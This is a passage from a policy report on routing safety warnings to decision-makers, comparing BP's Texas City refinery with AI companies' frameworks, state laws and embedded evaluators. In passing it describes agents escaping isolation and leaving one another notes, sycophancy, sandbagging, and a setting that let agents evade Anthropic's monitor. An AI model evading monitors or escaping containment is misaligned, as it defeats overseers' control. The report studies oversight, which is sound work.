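Cost targets were communicated more clearly through the company than safety information. In 1999 BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. One refinery leader thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City reduced its fixed costs by about 23% in a year, and cut capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%, or $33 million. Under Amoco and then BP, the site's capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000.

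In late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for another 25% budget cut for 2005. The refinery's leader objected and won back less than half of it. He had access to the right people and made a specific request, so his objection reached the executives in time and unfiltered, but they didn't give it enough weight to restore the full budget.

The decision to keep the open stack shows how a small, measurable saving can outweigh a hazard whose cost nobody has estimated. In 2002, engineers asked whether a new pipe to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, should be large enough to serve the unit that later exploded. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. The refinery's manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases", and the unit kept its open stack. He was also unsure what future regulations would require, which made the larger pipe harder to justify.

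The investigators differed somewhat on how much to blame the budget. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed inadequate resources among the root causes. The Baker Panel agreed that BP hadn't always provided enough resources, but couldn't tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. Texas City's maintenance spending had risen by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, so a rising maintenance budget could be a sign that a plant was deteriorating.

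### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as leaks. A leading indicator measures whether the protections against failure are in place, for example by counting overdue inspections. Companies need both for process safety because major accidents are too rare to show a trend, and the aim is to find problems before they cause one.

Leading indicators can mislead too. BP's Toledo refinery counted every overdue measuring point on its pipes, while Carson counted whole piping systems, so executives couldn't compare the two counts. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and many overdue pipes. At Whiting, BP gave the panel inconsistent figures three times before blaming errors in a maintenance database. Someone who doesn't depend on the result therefore needs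 to check each indicator.

After the explosion, Texas City's overdue inspections fell from 1,788 to 133 in a year. The comparison is imperfect because the accident and a hurricane had disrupted the refinery's operations in 2005, but BP could evidently reduce the backlog quickly once it had a strong enough reason.

### What the board was asked to watch

The Baker Panel wanted BP to develop leading and lagging process safety indicators for refinery managers, the chief executive and the board. It asked the board to monitor both the refineries' process safety performance and BP's progress on the panel's recommendations. For at least five years, an independent monitor was to report to the board annually, and the board was to report publicly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said BP should also appoint an outside director with experience of refineries and process safety. Such a director would be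 more likely to notice if a report gave injury rates but left out process safety.

There is little evidence on whether this helped. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to praise the crew for seven years without a lost-time injury. Later reviews again criticised the companies' reliance on injury figures. This suggests that BP hadn't applied the lesson across the company, but the disaster is a poor test of the panel's advice, which concerned refineries.

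Some physical precautions did spread. According to a later digest from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, that had an explosion in 2018 had moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and required blast-resistant ones from 2013. The board recommended such measures after the Texas City explosion, although the Superior refinery may have moved its trailers before that accident. Companies can act on a rule about trailers without first agreeing on how to measure safety.

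### Scores for the wrong hazard

An AI company can make BP's mistake with its evaluations. Suppose its leaders see a single safety score based on how often a model refuses to help with crimes. The score could rise every month while the model got better at hiding its errors or escaping its test environment. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o update scored well on safety evaluations that didn't cover sycophancy. A good score can be worse than no score if it gives executives a reason to dismiss a worried tester they would otherwise have listened to. Before relying on a score, executives could ask whether it would fall if the accident they most fear became more likely.

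## Reporting lines in AI companies' published safety frameworks

BP's leaders could have asked how many inspections were overdue at Texas City, but the figure wasn't in the reports they regularly read. AI companies can use their safety frameworks to decide in advance what safety information reaches their leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) each name at least some of the people who receive safety test results and decide what to do about them. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, and outsiders can't easily check how closely staff follow them.

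### From a test result to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability in a model: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Before OpenAI launches a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores the company has chosen in advance as a sign of danger. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the results are interpreted. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests.

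If a model has crossed the "High" threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then recommend a launch, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

This is clearer than the 2023 arrangement, when Mira Murati got different accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. If staff now disagree about whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The rule still depends on judgement, because it applies to models with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. If staff underestimate a model, they may never send it for review. OpenAI made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its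 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The team at the start of the reporting route may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework would read the same either way, so outsiders can't learn from it how many people now do the assessments.

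### Only measurable dangers get a threshold

OpenAI tracks a danger under the framework only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can build or adopt a test that closely follows the danger. It lists several other dangers as "Research Categories", such as a model's ability to work for long periods without direction, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its own safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group hears about these in periodic reviews, but they mostly affect a launch only if the model is also dangerous in one of the three tracked areas.

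OpenAI's rule is reasonable because nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure. But it favors measured signals within the safety process, even before anyone considers commercial figures. When agents used a message board to get around their isolation, their behavior was closer to "undermining safeguards" than to anything a hacking score would show.

OpenAI's framework would have done even less about GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI published the current version on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the sycophantic update. Under that version, a harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework leaves persuasion to other policies and covers small updates only if a model's abilities increase unexpectedly. A Capabilities Report therefore would not have covered a tester's impression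 that GPT-4o felt "slightly off".

By contrast, OpenAI acted on a tracked danger before it was certain, pausing work on its Astra model because the model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, called the evidence preliminary. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating two weeks later.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. In the 2025 version, it said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. But when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it still linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. A separate document that OpenAI (2026) published in May for legal purposes also leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

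### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and launching models. They "promptly" share their decision, the report and the criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

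Sending the criticism along with the report helps protect against filtering. NASA's mission managers got a three-minute version of a 40-minute briefing on Columbia, which left out most of the engineers' doubts. Anthropic's directors should be able to read its experts' objections in writing. At least 200 employees also receive the report without redactions, so people who know the original results can notice if something is missing. Until July, Anthropic had promised the full report to all staff with regular security clearance, but it decided some information was too sensitive. At OpenAI, employees can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

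The Responsible Scaling Officer's authority includes a say in whether relevant launches go ahead, but the policy doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the job from another co-founder in 2024, according to AI Productivity. A co-founder can probably argue with the chief executive more freely than a hired safety manager could. But a chief science officer has a stake in getting new models finished, and the Columbia investigators wanted to keep decisions about safety requirements away from anyone responsible for such work.

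Anthropic's board and trust normally learn of a decision after executives have made it. They have to approve the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks its rivals already create. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it has to confirm this rigorously, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Under both policies, commercial information about a competitor's release can directly weaken a safety requirement.

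Anthropic's staff can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The directors get a quarterly update on these reports, "whether substantiated or not", so executives aren't supposed to pass on only the complaints they believe. For Anthropic, this partly answers the question Senator Warren's office asked about OpenAI's hotline.

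These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy, but a model can behave strangely without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI's equivalent covers violations of its framework and concerns about how the company carries it out. The tester in the invented example, who suspects that a new model hides its mistakes, might not have a breach to report at either company. At Anthropic the tester could criticise the next Risk Report, but that report might not come out until months after the launch.

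### Google DeepMind and the four questions

In April, Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but the governance section thin. It also says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

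According to Google's yearly update on responsible AI (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Directors who meet managers may hear about a problem sooner than those who wait for a written report. But the council complements the launch reviews, so its members don't necessarily see a model's results before the model is released.

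The table compares the main routes on four questions. Some answers in the last column are inferred from what the companies require before a launch.

| Information | Who receives it? | How often? | Within what time limit? | What if nobody replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test results | Safety Advisory Group, then company leaders; a board committee oversees | Before each covered launch | Before the launch | A model rated High shouldn't launch |
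| Anthropic's draft Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Every 3–6 months | None for their approval | The report waits, but launches don't depend on it |
| Anthropic's approved Risk Report | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Every 3–6 months | "Promptly" | The decision usually stands |
| Anthropic staff's reports of breaches | A choice of executives, then the board | Quarterly updates to the board | "Promptly" for an investigation | Staff can try another recipient |
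| Google DeepMind's launch reviews | Launch Review forum | For each model launch | Before the launch | The model presumably doesn't launch |

The effect of leaving a safety report unanswered depends on which of these routes it takes. When a launch needs approval, people who want to release the model have a strong reason to chase a reply, so the commercial deadline speeds up the safety information. When executives have already decided and are only informing the board, the launch can go ahead even if no director reads the report. If someone notices a problem during a test, as an OpenAI team did in May 2026, there may be no pending launch to force anyone to answer.

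### Six months and an hourly count

Anthropic can go six months between Risk Reports, and the information in a report can be 30 days old when it comes out. Just before the next report, the latest one may therefore describe the company as it was seven months earlier. An hourly count of users, like the one OpenAI keeps for ChatGPT, produces more than 4,000 figures in six months. Each figure fits on a screen, whereas Anthropic's second Risk Report ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report.

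This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. A Risk Report is supposed to explain a judgement, which no dashboard can do, and staff can tell the chief executive about a bad test result on the day they get it. Boards don't usually follow sales hourly, and many see full financial results once a quarter, which is how often Anthropic's directors hear about possible breaches. The gap in frequency is therefore probably largest for executives and product managers, who can check usage at any time.

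Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start when the company makes that decision, so if a researcher suspects such a risk in March and the company takes until May to work out whether the suspicion is right, those two months add to latency but don't count towards the limit.

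Testing more often can lead to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) says in its history of the policy that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing them. It had also left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, so those tests could have underestimated the model. Users, by contrast, can be counted every hour without making any one count less accurate.

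Getting safety information faster can also be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds roughly 20% to the computing power a model needs. If a training run used $100 million worth of computing, the monitoring would cost about another $20 million. Anthropic wants to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything", which will presumably be expensive too. Usage figures cost far less to collect, because the company's servers already handle every request and can count them. Cost may therefore explain part of the difference in speed between commercial and safety information.

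### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in December 2025. The median governance score was 20%. A company that had copied the best governance practice from each of its peers would have scored 75%, a gap of 55 percentage points and the largest in the study. SaferAI suggests that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, companies could improve their reporting lines without waiting for those methods to improve.

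| What SaferAI assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall score | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | Median 20% |
| Dedicated executive risk officer | Median 0%; Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each |
| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies at 0% |

Eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, had the lowest overall score but did better on this point because it mentioned a related role. An internal auditor can check whether the reports that reach executives match what testers found. Without one, executives have to trust the people who write the reports.

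Most companies also scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which has detailed steps for the dangers it lists and few for any others.

The study grades documents, so a company could score zero on internal audit while employing excellent auditors, or score well even if staff ignore the officer it names. The grading involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by one of the study's researchers, Siméon Campos. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and Google DeepMind added its governance section two months later. The low governance scores are still fairly strong evidence that companies hadn't made public promises about who checks safety decisions, but they are weak evidence about how quickly a warning travels inside any of those companies.

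### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't rule out, unlike with earlier models, that it might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do so, but because of this uncertainty it released the model on 22 May 2025 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, that it had not applied to any earlier model. They included classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

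Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to go ahead if it could make that case or had the stricter safeguards in place. Doubt was therefore a reason for caution, and nobody had to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. Engineers on the space shuttle Columbia, by contrast, had been expected to prove that there was a danger.

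Anthropic could also act quickly because it had been building the safeguards since at least October 2024, seven months before it launched Opus 4. It had done much of the work in A, in the inequality D + L + A ≤ W, before it knew how the model would perform. A company that starts building protections only after a worrying result may have to choose between a long delay and an unsafe launch.

The case is weaker as a test of commercial pressure. Anthropic could take the warning seriously and still release its product, so we can't tell whether it would have cancelled the launch if the safeguards hadn't been ready. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it also removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users and that relatively few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the company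 still relaxed part of the standard shortly before having to meet it.

Protections also need checking after a launch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses a gap in the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company also retroactively worsened its rating of one type of chemical and biological risk. A better route to the chief executive wouldn't have helped, because the delay was in detecting the problem. The report also includes a review by Claude of one of the risk assessments. A model might well catch mistakes in such a long document, but it is hardly an independent reviewer of its own risks.

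In February 2026, Anthropic changed the rules it had used for Opus 4. It still promises to maintain the Level 3 protections, but it stopped setting fixed safeguards for more dangerous future abilities because it worried that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace of AI development. The same two executives would still hear about a doubt like the one about Opus 4, but in many situations they would have more freedom to decide how to respond.

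That freedom can lead to more caution as well as less. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. The pause is stronger evidence than Opus 4 that safety concerns can outweigh a launch at Anthropic, because holding back products is a bigger commercial sacrifice than adding safeguards to one. But it depended on a choice by the company's leaders, and the next chief executive could choose differently under the same policy.

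### The resignation of David Robinson

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Someone in Robinson's job can compare what testers found with what the final report contains, so his criticism deserves more weight than a general complaint from an employee far from the safety work. But a "broken" culture could mean that staff kept quiet, that managers softened the reports, or that executives read accurate reports and launched anyway. OpenAI's two-week pause in training supports its claim that it sometimes slows down, but the company could still have a problem with how staff raise concerns.

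Robinson's resignation and the Opus 4 decision are hard to compare because Anthropic's decision had a visible result, while Robinson gave a personal judgement of a whole company, which is soft information. OpenAI could make that judgement easier to assess by publishing when the Safety Advisory Group received each report, what it recommended and how long the company's leaders took to answer.

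## Legal deadlines and outside evaluators

California requires the largest AI companies to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to show those reports to the company's officers and directors. It doesn't require AI companies to publish how long their leaders take to answer a safety report. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also set deadlines for telling a government about serious incidents.

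### California's anonymous channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Vensure's *California Enacts New Safety and Disclose Requirements for AI Systems*. Its strictest duties fall on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

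These companies must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", or that the company has broken the law. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors "at least once each quarter", except any accused in the report.

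The law appears to require companies to share the reports themselves rather than a count or a summary, which makes filtering harder. OpenAI's directors in 2023 learned of several problems by chance, and a rule like this would have given them information that didn't depend on the chief executive choosing to mention it.

However, the channel is open only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and only for dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion in a single incident. The OpenAI staff who thought GPT-4o felt "slightly off" worked on the chatbot's tone and were worried about flattery, so they would probably have met neither condition. Other California whistleblower law still protects employees outside this group, but it doesn't give them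 the monthly updates or the route to directors.

Enforcement is also uneven. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a company fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework, but SB 53 does not apply this penalty to violations involving the internal channel. Employees can sue over those violations and recover their lawyers' fees if they win, but they have no obvious way to find out whether the directors received a report, so they may never know they have grounds to sue.

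The protection against retaliation is stronger. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company has to prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

### A warning six weeks before a harm

Suppose a safety researcher reports a risk through the channel on 2 January and the harm happens six weeks later, on 13 February. A company that shares reports with its directors on the last day of each quarter would share this one on 31 March, 46 days after the harm, without breaking the law.

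How soon directors hear of the researcher's warning depends on when in the quarter it arrives. If they get reports every 13 weeks and the warning is equally likely to come at any time, the chance that they hear of it within six weeks is 6/13, or about 46%. The wait can also be much longer than 13 weeks. On one reading of "once each quarter", a company could share reports on 1 January and not again until 30 June, so a warning raised on 2 January would wait 179 days.

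The dates of the Hugging Face break-in show how much luck can affect whether directors hear of a danger in time. An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet around 26 May 2026, about 46 days before the attack. If someone had reported this through the channel, and OpenAI shared reports at the end of each quarter, its directors would have heard on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. If OpenAI had already shared that quarter's reports in early May, it could have held this one until 30 September, after the attack. It's also unclear whether the team would have thought the danger catastrophic enough to report.

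The monthly update may do more good than the quarterly one. In the invented case, the researcher would hear back by early February, at least 11 days before the harm. If the company had done nothing, the researcher could go to the attorney general or to someone inside the company with authority to act, and SB 53 protects both steps. One employee would have to judge whether the company's answer is good enough, but that employee already knows about the problem, and the directors may not.

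Quarterly sharing is the legal minimum, and a company can tell its directors the same day. Anthropic's policy of quarterly updates on reported breaches matches that minimum, which suggests that the minimum can easily become normal practice.

### Deadlines for telling a government

Under SB 53, a company must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

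New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within "seventy-two hours from a determination" that it happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a 24-hour limit for immediate dangers, like California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same two limits and copies California's internal channel, including the quarterly sharing with directors.

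Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they are meeting duties in the EU's AI Act that have applied since August 2025. In the version published in July 2025, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories must also name who in the company oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who monitors them, and who assures the board or another independent body that the process works. Many companies' frameworks didn't name people for each of these roles when SaferAI graded them. The Code doesn't set a deadline for a particular warning to reach the board.

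| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the company's leaders must receive | Time to report an incident to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Staff reports, at least quarterly | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | In use by companies that signed it | Assurance about risk management, at no fixed interval | 2 to 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger |
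| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Staff reports, at least quarterly | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger |

### Whether a state deadline speeds up news inside the company

A company is unlikely to tell a state about a critical incident until a lawyer, and probably an executive, has approved the report. A 72-hour reporting deadline should therefore also push staff to tell at least one senior person within that time.

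How much pressure a legal deadline puts on a company to report incidents quickly to its executives depends on when the clock starts. In Illinois, it starts when the company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If an on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, executives have a strong reason to make sure that engineers report incidents immediately. A deadline that runs only from a formal determination creates less pressure, because a company can put off deciding what happened.

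State deadlines do much less to speed up warnings, because California, New York and Illinois mostly define critical incidents by harm that has already happened. Three of the four kinds in California's SB 53 involve death, injury or actual catastrophic damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Agents leaving one another notes during a hacking test might well not qualify. In the Hugging Face case, the long delay came before the July alert, when there was no incident to report. OpenAI's responders reported to executives within about a day of the alert, so a state deadline would have saved little time.

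Two other provisions of SB 53 come closer to covering warnings. The first requires large companies to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Whoever gathers those assessments may notice a problem while doing so.

The law also requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework promised to inform the board of certain test results within ten days, missing that deadline could cost the company up to $1 million. This gives companies a good reason to promise to report results "promptly" instead of setting a specific deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's required frameworks as identical to California's.

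The public can't yet check whether any of this has made companies faster. California exempts incident reports and employees' reports from its public records law. It will publish anonymised yearly summaries of both from January 2027, but it isn't required to include how long information took to reach executives.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the other two states by requiring large companies to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

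The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company. The company pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must contain a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real power to carry out its framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

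An auditor with this access might notice a gap like the one that kept Texas City's overdue inspections out of BP executives' regular reports. However, the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, such as following its own framework. If the framework sets no deadline for telling the board, a company that takes three months to do so can still pass. And because the audits are annual, an auditor is more likely to find out afterwards why a warning was lost than to catch it in time for decision-makers to act.

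### The White House Accord

Companies may have outside auditors sooner under a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed it.

The companies and the administration did not agree on dates for the Accord until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five dates.

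| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | End of December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal standards for these controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check its compliance | End of January 2027 |

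The promise about the board is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim to have" the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But a first meeting in January could give directors a reason to ask for information they don't normally get. Stan notes that the pledges set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore satisfy the December deadline by signing a contract, and its directors could meet in January before the auditor has found anything.

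### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year depends heavily on what the company has written down. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its employees do, and they usually work in its offices. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses in the United States already have resident inspectors.

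*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, explains how this could work. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could make the system mislabel an agent's activity, so that the monitors no longer covered it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

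Anthropic acted quickly even though METR's public report mentions no formal procedure for escalating a finding. But closing a gap in monitoring requires little sacrifice from a company. Acting quickly would be much harder if a finding could delay a flagship model, and Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to handle such a finding.

| Where a serious finding goes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
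|---|---|---|
| No agreed route | The company can use its existing procedures | Evaluators have nowhere to turn if it does nothing |
| A senior employee responsible for safety | A named person has to oversee the response | That person may play down the finding or lack the power to act |
| The board or another independent body | Someone else can step in if managers don't | It needs real authority and a clear rule for what to send it |
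| A government body | It may be able to investigate or order changes | Companies may refuse to host evaluators |

They recommend that evaluators raise concerns with the senior employee first, then take serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, evaluators would go to government only as a last resort. They also recommend that evaluators be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Companies could remove sensitive information from these reports, but not findings that merely make them look bad.

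Keeping evaluators inside a company continuously would help most with the slow routing of information to decision-makers. They could hear about a worrying observation in a meeting or message thread, and take it to the board themselves if nobody acted on it. They could also notice that managers had ignored an earlier recommendation, which a visiting evaluator might not discover until the next review. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI did not establish how staff had handled the warnings, but evaluators checking a company's monitoring could examine how long alerts took to reach someone with authority.

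Charnock and colleagues don't say what makes a concern serious enough for the board, and they set no time limit for the senior employee's answer. A finding could therefore stall with that employee while the evaluators and the company argue about whether it is "unresolved".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman later said OpenAI would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

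### What it costs to let evaluators in

Evaluators who work in a company's office may overhear trade secrets unrelated to safety. Companies can reduce this risk with company laptops, limited permissions and a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor. Evaluators who stay for years may also grow too friendly with the staff they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings.

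Outside evaluations also take up staff time. The company has to vet and supervise the evaluators, and testing live monitors can set off false alarms. Few organisations can do this work now, so they may have to take people away from testing models before release. Outside testers already complain that they get too little time for those tests.

Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the costs. The two assessments so far support their view that the work is feasible and can find real faults, but both were short and narrow. Neither shows whether a permanent team would bring bad news to a company's leaders sooner.

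### Legal risk and what people write down

More outside scrutiny could leave executives with less information if employees worry that a lawyer will one day read their doubts. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues warn that courts could also order a company to hand over incident reports and board minutes once it shares them with evaluators. Staff may also censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive conversations where evaluators can't see them.

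This would do the most damage to soft information, such as a tester's impression that a model feels evasive. Companies have to keep test scores to do their work, but a tester can easily decide not to write down an impression. At OpenAI, the clearest known record of the concern about GPT-4o's sycophancy was a Slack channel. If the team had discussed it only over lunch, outsiders might never have learned of it, and an executive who wanted to check before the launch might not have found it.

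SB 53 gives AI companies reasons both to keep written records about catastrophic risk and to avoid them. It bans materially false or misleading statements about such risk, so an internal note that contradicts a company's public assurances could become evidence against it. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", which would be harder to prove without a record of the company's reasoning. Nobody appears to have measured which incentive is stronger in AI companies. Agreements with outside evaluators can help a little, for example by requiring evaluators to warn the company when a court demands their notes, but they can't guarantee that the notes will stay private.

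### Reports written to meet a deadline

Tight deadlines can also produce reports that say very little. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company could meet these requirements in a few lines. Charnock and colleagues also argue that a fixed end date can discourage evaluators from following up on an unexpected finding.

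A short first report is less of a problem if a fuller one follows. California and Illinois let companies amend their reports but don't require it, so a short one may remain the only one. The EU Code calls for regular updates until an incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days.

Inside a company, an incomplete report is often much better than a late one. If OpenAI's incident leaders had received a two-line message in May 2026 saying that agents in a test had reached the internet and were leaving one another notes, they would have known more than they did in July, and they could have asked for the details.

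## Ways to give safety signals an equal route

A two-line message about escaped agents would have helped OpenAI only if someone with authority had read it. Hospitals face the same problem every day, when a laboratory has to tell a busy doctor that a patient may be in danger. They have written rules for this, and some have measured how quickly staff respond, so they are the best available model for getting a safety signal to a decision-maker on time. The precedents for dealing with unmeasured, filtered and outweighed signals are weaker, and AI companies have published very little about what they have tried.

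### A clock on each concern

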